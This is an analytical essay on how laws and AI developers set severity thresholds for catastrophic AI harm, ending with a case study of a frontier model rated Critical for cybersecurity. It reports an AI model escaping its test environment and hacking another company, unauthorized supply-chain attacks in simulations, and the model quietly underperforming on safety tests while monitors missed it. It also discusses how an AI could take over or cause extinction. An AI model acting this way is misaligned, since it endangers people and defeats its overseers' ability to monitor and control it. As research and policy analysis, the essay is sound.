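**Deaths and injuries.** The law adds deaths and serious injuries together, although the committee's summary shortens this to "more than 50 deaths". OpenAI's framework for complying with the law also refers to more than 50 fatalities. The cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people and severely injured about 50, which puts it at or slightly above California's figure only because the law counts injuries. The nerve gas attack in the earlier example, with 40 deaths and 3,000 grave injuries, would be about 60 times that figure.

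**Property and wider losses.** Suppose an autonomous AI attack destroys $300 million in machines and data and closes several ports for two weeks, costing other businesses $4 billion in sales. A broad measure of economic cost would put the harm at $4.3 billion. On a plain reading, California's law counts only the $300 million, which is well under its threshold. A court might include some of the lost sales, because the law defines property to include intangible property. The final text excludes falls in share prices.

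**Types of conduct.** Suppose criminals use a model to find flaws in hospital software, then shut down the hospitals themselves, and 120 patients die. This would have counted under the July version, because the model assisted in a cyberattack that killed more than 100 people. It doesn't count under the final law, because humans directed the attack, even though the death toll is more than twice the new figure. A model that mistakenly recommended fatal drug doses to 500 patients would probably fall outside the definition too, because such a mistake is neither murder nor assault. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, however many people die.

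The early version of SB 1047 covered only harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. SB 53 covers harms to which the model materially contributed. Meta's framework changed in a similar way, from requiring a unique contribution to requiring a substantial one. If trained chemists could have made a weapon anyway but made it faster with a model's help, the resulting harm might not meet the early SB 1047 test but could still meet SB 53's.

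SB 53 makes an exception for information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Foundation models are the broadly trained, general-purpose models that the law regulates. A developer can therefore cite a textbook to show that information was already available, but not a competitor's chatbot. Without this condition, each developer could excuse its model by citing the others' models, and the threshold would rise with every new release.

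**Single incidents.** Suppose a model gives expert-level help to people who make chemical weapons, leading to 40 separate attacks over a year, each with 10 deaths and 15 serious injuries. Each attack's 25 casualties fall below California's figure, although the year's total is 1,000 (400 deaths and 600 serious injuries). On the British scale, each attack would score a 2 for deaths, while a single event with 400 deaths would score a 4.

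Suppose a second model creates no such stream of attacks but has a 2% chance per year of contributing to one attack that kills 60 people. That averages 1.2 deaths a year, less than 1/300 of the first model's toll. If 2% is a material risk, only the second model's risk counts as catastrophic under the law.

The July version might have covered the 40 attacks as a single scheme if one organization had planned them all, but not if 40 unconnected groups were responsible. The final law's definitions section does not define "incident", so lawyers could also argue about whether 40 coordinated attacks on one morning count as one incident.

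The restriction still has a reasonable purpose. Almost any product with a billion users will eventually contribute to more than 50 serious injuries, as cars and ladders do. A law that added up all of them would cover nearly every popular model and would no longer single out catastrophes. Legislators could cover the 40 attacks and still leave out unrelated accidents by adding up only harms that occur within a fixed period and share a cause, such as the same weapon or the same flaw in a model's safeguards.

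California's law also sets lower severity levels for the incidents that developers must report. These "critical safety incidents" include any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. They also include a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company might therefore have to report a warning sign long before the number of people harmed approaches 50.

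### New York, Illinois, Europe and Congress

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill set its threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, and prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Amendments replaced this definition of harm with California's and removed the prohibition. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

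Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on the same day, has stricter requirements. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California's legislators had considered requiring audits from 2030 but dropped the proposal.

The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model. The definition sets no minimum death toll, and the harm doesn't have to come from a single incident,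 so the 40 chemical attacks could well count.

As a first filter, the Act presumes that a model is capable enough to be covered if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Providers of these models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025. They must also report serious incidents, and one death is enough to make an incident serious.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It specifies four systemic risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Providers who sign the code commit not to go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable, but they set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and no official number determines when they must stop.

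US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy would evaluate advanced AI systems for the likelihood of several kinds of adverse incident, including loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, quote the bill's definition of loss of control, which covers a system that pursues goals its designers did not intend or operates beyond its intended scope. Most parts of this definition require no harm. Read literally, it would cover a customer service program that started to write poetry. Yet the bill would prohibit developers from deploying an advanced system outside the evaluation program, with fines of at least $1 million a day.

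To separate such trivial cases from serious ones, Stix and colleagues use the economic threshold for national-level events from the 2011 US risk assessment. They call anything below it a "deviation".

| Law or bill | Severity level | Required link to AI | Main consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Model causes or enables the harm | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Vetoed in 2024 |
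| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Model contributes materially, in a single incident | Published framework, risk summaries, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
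| EU AI Act | Significant impact on the market, health, safety, rights or society | Risk specific to the most capable models | Risk assessment and reduction, incident reports | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| US AI Risk Evaluation Act | No figure for loss of control | System's own behavior | Federal evaluation as a condition of deployment | Proposed |

### Severity and legal consequences

A low severity level makes more sense in a law that requires information than in one that stops a model, because wrongly requiring information does much less harm than wrongly stopping a model. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be.

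Suppose a model has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster, and the government values each life saved at $10 million. A published risk assessment costs the developer $200,000 and prevents one in ten such disasters, because outside experts notice a flaw in the safeguards. A ban on the model would prevent the disaster with certainty, but the public would lose $500 million in benefits. If the disaster would kill N people:

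- The assessment is worth 1% × 10% × N × $10 million, or $10,000 × N. This exceeds its cost if N is more than 20.
- The ban is worth 1% × N × $10 million, or $100,000 × N. This exceeds its cost if N is more than 5,000.

With these numbers, a government should demand the assessment for possible disasters with as few as 21 deaths, but ban the model only if the disaster would kill thousands. The gap grows if the larger disaster is also less likely. At a probability of 0.1%, the ban is worthwhile only if the disaster would kill more than 50,000 people. The same government could reasonably apply both rules to the same model, with very different severity levels.

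The calculation also leaves out what agencies can learn from reports about smaller events. An agency that receives reports only about disasters with thousands of deaths may receive none for decades, and so learn nothing about which safeguards fail. OpenAI's worry that smaller harms would distract from the most severe ones is a good reason to be selective about what halts a project, but a weak reason not to publish a risk assessment.

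Legislators have followed this logic only in part. New York's followed it when they removed the prohibition and halved the number of people in the threshold. California's did the opposite, combining a prohibition with a threshold of $500 million in SB 1047 but setting a threshold of $1 billion in the milder SB 53. The proposed federal act departs furthest from the logic, since it would make deployment conditional on an evaluation of harms of any size.

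A transparency law can also make developers' voluntary promises enforceable. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a developer that promises in its framework to halt development at a certain capability could be fined for breaking that promise. This gives companies a reason to leave such promises out of the frameworks the law covers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a promise to halt development of models with Critical capabilities, but the framework OpenAI wrote for California does not.

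Little of the dispute over SB 53 was about the figures. According to the California Assembly committee's July summary, critics of AI safety laws argued that the evidence was too limited to justify regulation and that early safeguards could stifle innovation. Two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

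The committee's September analysis lists 13 ways in which legislators narrowed the bill to meet such objections. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the audits. The list omits the change from 100 people to 50, which broadened the bill.

The figure in SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" may stay the same for some time. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", so that they keep up with technology and international standards. This requirement doesn't cover the definition of "catastrophic risk".

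## What must an AI be able to do to cause each level of harm?

An AI model can contribute to a mass-casualty attack just by being good at teaching the human who carries it out. To seize control from humanity, an AI would have to carry out long plans of its own, hide them and resist attempts to switch it off. Killing everyone looks harder still, because AI systems depend on people to run power stations and make computer chips. But an AI that had already taken control could acquire the missing abilities afterwards, so the ability to take over may be enough to cause extinction.

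The harm an AI can cause depends on more than its capability. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also consider its autonomy, access to tools and systems, persistence and strategic competence, and the weakness of the surrounding safeguards. They stress that a disaster doesn't require all of these. A system with little autonomy can still help a harmful user, and a single action through a powerful interface can do great damage without a long-term plan.

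### Mass-casualty harm: helping novices and helping experts

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one mainly covers known weapons, and the higher one mainly covers new ones.

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What the model makes possible | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | More frequent terrorist attacks; no figure |
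| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or making a regulated or new biological agent without human intervention | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining a weapon and using it | "Catastrophic" damage; no figure |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team with some expertise | Designing and using a new weapon without a world-leading specialist | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |

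Within each pair, the possible harm varies widely. The Tokyo sarin attack, which used a known chemical agent, killed 14 people. A new biological agent as lethal and contagious as the worst known ones could, by OpenAI's account, kill millions, and society would have few defences against it. An attack that killed 1.4 million people would be 100,000 times as deadly as the one in Tokyo. OpenAI nevertheless uses the same definition of severe harm, "thousands" of deaths or grave injuries, for both thresholds.

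Anthropic's COVID-19 benchmark is more concrete than the word "catastrophic" but still imprecise. Countries have recorded seven million deaths from the disease, but estimates based on excess mortality are at least twice that. The benchmark also refers to consequences in general, so a weapon that killed fewer people but led to two years of school and border closures might meet it.

To help create a new weapon, a model has to solve problems that few people can solve, so good tutoring is not enough. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. If the team had only the best AI models of 2023, it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist from design through deployment.

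A model also reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological agent by itself. Because a regulated agent may be a known one, the weapon might be no deadlier than those the High threshold covers, but the attacker would no longer need skilled people to make it.

Developers disagree about which abilities are more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' biological thresholds as of May 2025. Microsoft gave its top rating, Critical, both to a model that helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat and to one that makes it much easier for low-skilled people to develop and deliver a known threat. OpenAI puts help for novices one level lower. Microsoft's choice would make sense if far more unskilled people than experts have violent intentions, because many small attacks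 can add up to a large toll.

A model's help is rarely enough on its own to cause harm. The Forum cautions that even with good instructions, an attacker may still lack a laboratory or dangerous materials. It therefore recommends using the novice threshold mainly to decide when to do further risk assessment or add safeguards. A model that can teach novices well adds less danger in a country where suppliers check their customers carefully than in one where they sell to anybody.

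As the possible harm grows, safeguards also have to stop stronger attackers. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against individuals, small teams and opportunistic thieves of model weights. For new weapons, even well-resourced groups should be unlikely to get around the model's restrictions reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Once AI can automate the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development, possible attackers include the most powerful states and the developer's own staff, including the chief executive.

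### Civilizational damage: skill or access

To break the infrastructure a large society depends on, an AI has to cause failures in many places at once. It could do this if it were very good at breaking into computer systems, the ability covered by OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, or if it had modest abilities but people had already put it in charge of those systems. The research organization RAND ran a crisis exercise in which an AI controlled robots, drones and the systems behind water and power supplies.

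Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures at essential institutions may become correlated if the institutions rely on the same AI models. Suppose five companies supply a continent's electricity, and each uses AI to balance supply and demand. Each company's AI has a 1% chance per year of a fault that causes a long blackout. If the systems fail independently, the chance that all five fail in the same year is one in ten billion, but if they use the same model and any fault affects every copy, the chance is one in a hundred. The AI is no more capable in the second case, so a capability test would not detect the difference.

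Sienicki and Sienicki define civilizational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain global civilization, so even a blackout across a continent would not necessarily qualify. They argue that the step from disruption to collapse and the step from collapse to extinction each need their own evidence. To show that a blackout would lead to collapse, someone would have to explain why engineers could not restart the grid by hand, and why the failure would spread to food, water and government faster than people could respond. One explanation would be an AI that actively interfered with repairs, but it would need much more autonomy than an AI that malfunctioned.

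### Loss of control: Carlsmith's sweet spot

An AI that tried to take control by force would face opponents who could change their defences and switch off its computers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Axios says that to do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. It also notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

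An AI may need less ability to begin a takeover than to complete one. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI requires only a "moderate" capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge, combined with heavy reliance on the AI and extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic thinks this danger will first arise inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. OpenAI has a similar concern about models with strong hacking skills that can work alone for long periods. If such a model could bypass the company's monitoring, OpenAI might be unable to track any other risk.

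People may want to build AI that comes close to these abilities because it could help make later AI safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), calls the most promising stage of development a "sweet spot" and defines it by two conditions:

- AI systems are capable enough to radically improve humanity's ability to develop AI safely, to evaluate its risks and to restrain its development when necessary.
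- They have no option for disempowering humanity that would succeed with more than a trivial probability, given the countermeasures in place.

The sweet spot is a case of the useful-but-safe range. The valuable work is safety research, broadly understood, and the harm is humanity's disempowerment.

An AI that would gladly take over still meets the second condition if it has no realistic way to do so. The upper end of the sweet spot therefore depends on the world as well as on the AI. Better cybersecurity makes it harder for an AI to copy itself to outside computers, and faster vaccine development weakens any threat it could make with a pathogen. Safe AI can help with both, and so extend the range in which more capable AI is still safe. Carlsmith contrasts this feedback loop with another, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. He thinks disaster is likely if the second loop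 runs much faster than the first and nobody slows it down.

Carlsmith argues that if developers can slow down for only a limited time, the sweet spot is an especially good place to do it. A year's delay there would give them a year of safety research by very capable AI, whereas a delay before that stage would leave most of the work to humans. He acknowledges that developers who race ahead while promising to stop just before AI becomes dangerous may not stop in time, and that earlier attempts at restraint could give them useful practice.

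Carlsmith is not sure that the sweet spot exists, because AI might be able to disempower humanity by the time it can radically improve safety work. Even if it exists, it might be so narrow that AI progress carries developers through it in a few months. Developers might also fail to get good safety work out of AI that is capable of it, for example because they can't tell good research from bad. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) also expresses doubt that there will be a clear gap in time between when AI can do expert-level AI research on its own and when AI becomes dangerous.

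OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement supports the first of these worries. A superhuman AI research scientist would be one way to reach the Critical level, and OpenAI warns that the resulting acceleration could endanger human control. An AI that could transform safety research would probably be close to that level, since safety research and AI development use many of the same skills. Even if it could not take over itself, it could quickly help produce a successor able to do so.

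The sweet spot shrinks if "dangerous" means capable of contributing to mass casualties. Suppose, on an invented scale of capability, that AI starts to transform safety research at 60 and could disempower humanity, despite the countermeasures, at 80. Carlsmith's sweet spot is then 20 points wide. Suppose also that a model without safeguards could help novices carry out a mass-casualty attack from 40 upwards. If that is the harm to prevent, there is no sweet spot, because the model becomes dangerous before it can transform safety research. If filters and monitoring raise the danger threshold to 70, the sweet spot is 10 points wide.

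The range shrinks less if the developer keeps the model in-house. Safety research might need only a few hundred vetted users, so novices would have no access to the model and couldn't misuse it. The remaining dangers are a thief, a malicious employee and the AI itself, which might be too weak to defeat humanity but still able to kill many people. A developer could therefore reasonably use a model for safety research while refusing to release it to the public.

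Countermeasures against a hostile AI do much less to stop people from giving up control voluntarily. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how institutions could hand over one decision after another because AI seemed more efficient or reliable. Each step might be reasonable, yet together they could weaken the institutions through which people challenge and revise decisions. An AI could cause this outcome without defeating anyone, as long as it was useful enough for people to rely on it. AI in Carlsmith's sweet spot meets that condition by definition. Carlsmith lists harmful delegation, even to well-behaved AI, among the possible drawbacks of using AI for safety work.

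### Extinction: the RAND study

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to work out what an AI would need in order to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, summarized it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team of three tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They didn't count the collapse of society as extinction, or any disaster that left even a small viable group of survivors.

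The researchers examined three possible means:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, people are too numerous and too widely dispersed for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone.
- **Pathogens.** They could not rule out extinction from an engineered pandemic, but could not establish that it was likely either. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to find and kill them afterwards.
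- **Geoengineering.** They concluded that gases with a far stronger warming effect than carbon dioxide could make the Earth uninhabitable if somebody secretly produced enough of them. The necessary amount is smaller than the world's annual output of plastic.

A pandemic could kill most of humanity and still fall far short of extinction. A disease that killed seven billion people, a thousand times COVID-19's recorded toll, would leave about a billion alive. One that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors out of eight billion people, a disease would have to kill more than 99.99995%.

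Geoengineering was the clearest route to extinction and came closest to disproving the hypothesis. However, The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers admitting that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in producing the gases. AI's role is less obvious in this scenario than in the other routes to extinction.

The study found that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

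- the objective of causing it
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection

The first is a goal, which a person could supply. The other three are abilities that evaluators could test for, at least in principle. A developer that treated the list as its danger threshold could release a model that lacked any one item on it. For example, it could release a model that was excellent at deception and at controlling laboratories but could not survive without human technicians, even though that model might still be able to kill billions of people.

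The researchers acknowledged that looking at each means separately could understate the risk, because an adversary might combine several and a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Vermeer still opposes halting AI development over such an uncertain danger. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research.

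The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, rejected the study's conclusion in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), arguing that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three means, and that researchers can't reliably predict the plans of something much smarter than they are. A commenter on the article replied that even a very intelligent AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the critics should name a strategy RAND had missed. The Observatory is right that ruling out one means and doubting two others is little evidence about the rest, but a developer can't design a test for a strategy that nobody has described.

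The Observatory also objects that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender. The same proportion of today's world population would be about a million people, well below the death toll of COVID-19. The comparison understates what conquest takes, because a German army was already in the Netherlands and had been fighting there for days. An AI without an army would have to find another way to enforce a surrender. Still, a takeover could plausibly involve far fewer deaths than extinction, and an AI that manipulated people or paid them to help might not need to kill anyone.

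### Does extinction need more capability than takeover?

An AI that killed everyone would have to do the work that it could have made people do if it had controlled them instead. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that killing everyone would destroy the system that keeps the AI running, including the electricity grid and the factories that make its chips. Some of the expertise needed to run that system is local and hard to copy, and robots with hands as good as a person's would not automatically have the skills of the people they replaced. An AI could be confident of managing without people only if it had tested its entire supply chain.

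In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposes the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems that could go on growing in number without any physical or mental work by humans. If a plague killed everyone, these systems would keep the power plants running, repair what broke and eventually mine new materials. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers such systems plausible within five to ten years.

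The spread of robots could shorten the wait. RAND warns in a separate paper that a software update might be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, describes a faster route in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, in which car factories could switch to making robots, as factories switched to weapons in wartime, with superintelligent AI directing the machines. As an intermediate step, AI could coach unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones.

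Self-sufficiency matters less if the attacker doesn't care whether the AI survives. This could be true of a human group bent on extinction, or of an AI whose goal didn't depend on its own future. Such an attacker would need the AI to work only until its part in the killing was done. In a pandemic, the AI would still have to find isolated survivors after much of the power supply had failed. With geoengineering, it might have nothing left to do after releasing the gases, which stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. RAND's third requirement therefore seems stronger for pathogens than for greenhouse gases.

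For an AI that wants to survive, killing everyone in a single attack seems to require more capability than taking control. But the AI could take control first and kill everyone later. The Observatory argues that after a loss of control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and over any period. Suppose an AI takes control in 2029, when it still depends on human workers, and becomes self-sufficient in 2035. During those six years, it could order people to build robots and power plants, and then test whether its factories ran without human workers. It could work through the difficulties that AI Impacts describes, and nobody would be in a position to stop it.

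This reply assumes that the AI keeps control throughout, although its workers could strike or sabotage the machines it needed. It also assumes that the AI would eventually want people dead, or would pursue other goals without caring whether they survived. Neither is certain, so a takeover need not end in extinction. But if people could not regain control during the years when the AI still depended on them, it could become self-sufficient after the takeover. A developer that waited for signs of self-sufficiency before treating AI as an extinction threat might then not recognize the threat until after the AI had taken over.

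## What happened when a model crossed a line drawn for catastrophic harm?

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, which the company had linked to catastrophe in writing. OpenAI still released the model to the public two days later, restricting only its strongest hacking abilities to vetted users.

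### The threshold and the rule

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

- find unknown flaws in many hardened (well-protected) critical systems and write working code to exploit them, without human help
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal

Alongside the threshold, OpenAI warned that finding and using flaws in all software "could lead to catastrophe from unilateral actors", who might hack military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself. It gave no figure for this catastrophe, so readers have to rely on the framework's general definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars.

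The feared harm involves "all software", but the threshold requires success against only "many" systems. A model can therefore reach the Critical level well before it could cause the catastrophe, which makes sense for a warning line.

Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development at this level only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the company itself judges whether they are adequate. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

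### From suspicion to release

The case began when an unreleased OpenAI model other than Astra escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was one of at least three escapes by OpenAI's AI agents in three weeks, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks.

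OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its Astra model. It paused the internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

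On 18 August, many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still paused, and OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company restarted a large run on 28 August, after tightening its requirements. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold.

The evidence came from standard tests and from long, supervised attempts to break into real software. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected Astra had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra also discovered and used two unreported flaws.

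In the supervised attempts described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts watched Astra for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a widely used browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

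The system card also compares Astra with OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, an outside security lab, ran two of these tests.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Working out how a program functions without its source code, within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Breaking software similar to parts of OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
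| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Long attacks with many steps | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The public version of Astra is much less useful to an attacker than the version for vetted defenders. When OpenAI asked them to write code proving that a flaw could be exploited, the public version completed 2.4% of the tasks and the defenders' version completed 92%.

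At least three explanations could account for OpenAI's release of a model it had linked to catastrophe. The safeguards may have lowered the risk enough, hacking skill may be a poor proxy for catastrophe, or commercial pressure may have led OpenAI to release the model anyway. More than one may be true.

### Were the safeguards enough?

OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". They are meant to stop criminals from misusing Astra and to stop Astra from taking harmful actions without permission. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, blocks some that the model does not refuse, monitors the model's behavior and vets users who want more access.

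Some of the test results support OpenAI's conclusion. Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests that attackers had disguised to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside firms found no way around the safeguards that was serious enough to meet the test's criteria. OpenAI's own search found some new ways to get help with exploits, and the company added further protections in response.

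But attackers can try again after a refusal, so a refusal rate of 91.5% does not mean the risk falls by 91.5%. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. The other safeguards exist partly for this reason. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how likely a severe attack is with all of them in place.

The evidence about Astra's behavior is mixed. OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking tasks and planted a tempting target that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a different test, which simulated a cybersecurity exercise with internet access apparently left on by accident. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more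 often than two earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.

According to the system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reported a higher rate from results AISI published in late September.

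AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, and Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation. The results therefore cast more doubt on the model's training than on the safeguards as a whole. There is also some reason to doubt the monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and Kovacs reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (2026) that the company's monitors had mostly missed the model's underperformance on some safety tasks.

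Whether the remaining risk is acceptable also depends on the severity level. Suppose Astra without safeguards would raise the yearly probability of a $200 billion attack by 1 percentage point, and the safeguards remove 95% of that increase. The remaining 0.05 points amount to an average loss of $100 million a year. The benefits of a model that helps defenders repair software could easily outweigh that loss. If the 0.05 points were instead a 1-in-2,000 yearly risk of human extinction, hardly anyone would call the safeguards sufficient.

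### Is hacking skill a good proxy for catastrophe?

To kill thousands of people, an attacker with a working exploit still needs a target whose failure is deadly, and has to stay inside it long enough to do damage that engineers can't quickly repair. Most of OpenAI's tests ended once the model had broken in.

Irregular's results are also hard to reconcile with a threshold based on hardened targets. Astra found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and the model solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", or OpenAI may have given more weight to its own experts' results.

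In the Hugging Face incident, however, a model used its hacking skill to carry out a real break-in at a company nobody had asked it to attack. The damage was far below the framework's figures for severe harm, but the incident makes it hard to dismiss the tests as laboratory exercises.

How good a proxy hacking skill is depends on the size of the harm. In the system card, OpenAI lists three kinds of catastrophe that it considered:

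- an exploit that could spread by itself through a widely used system
- disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure
- a major intrusion into international finance with "multibillion-dollar consequences"

A loss of $5 billion would fit the last description, and a self-spreading attack about as costly as NotPetya ($10 billion) would fit the first. OpenAI therefore seems to have planned its safeguards around some harms well below its official severity level. Astra's skills indicate the risk of those harms much better than the risk of an attack that kills thousands.

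No publicly known attack carried out with Astra has come close to causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Astra's role in smaller crimes could easily have gone unnoticed, because victims often can't tell which tools an attacker used.

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence because only three months have passed since the release. Even if Astra had raised the yearly probability of a severe attack by 4 percentage points, the chance of no such attack in three months would be about 99%. We also can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the danger was small to begin with. People will learn more if a model with similar skills becomes freely available without safeguards. If a year or two then passes without a severe attack, hacking skill will look like a poor predictor of catastrophe.

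### Commercial pressure

The timing gives some grounds for suspicion. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after first warning about it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and a restricted model, Mythos 5.1, on the day OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to give a release date that day. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

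Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, linked Astra's release to the "years of research and big bets" behind the model. That would be a commercial reason rather than a safety one, though a news report is weak evidence of a company's motives.

OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while applying it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the revision came just as models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. That timing invites the suspicion that OpenAI wanted easier rules, although the changes it described in August added monitoring and security requirements.

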